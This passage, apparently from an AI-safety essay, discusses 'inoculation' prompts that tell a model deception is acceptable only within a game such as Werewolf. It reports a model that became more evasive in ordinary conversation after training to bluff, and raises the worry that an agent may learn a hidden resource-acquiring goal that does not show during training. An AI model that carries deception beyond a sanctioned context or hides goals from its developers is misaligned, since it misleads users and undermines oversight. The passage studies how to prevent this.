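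Developers could try inoculation in Werewolf by telling the model that all the players have agreed to bluff and that bluffing is acceptable only in the game. The rules already imply something like this, yet He and colleagues' model became more evasive in ordinary conversations after training. Developers could test the explicit statement directly by training hidden players with and without it, then comparing them in conversations where a lie would gain them nothing. Inoculating against Ngo's other worries would be harder. As Wichers and colleagues point out, the developer has to know the unwanted behaviour in advance to write the prompt, and a forager that has learned the goal of acquiring resources may not show it during training.
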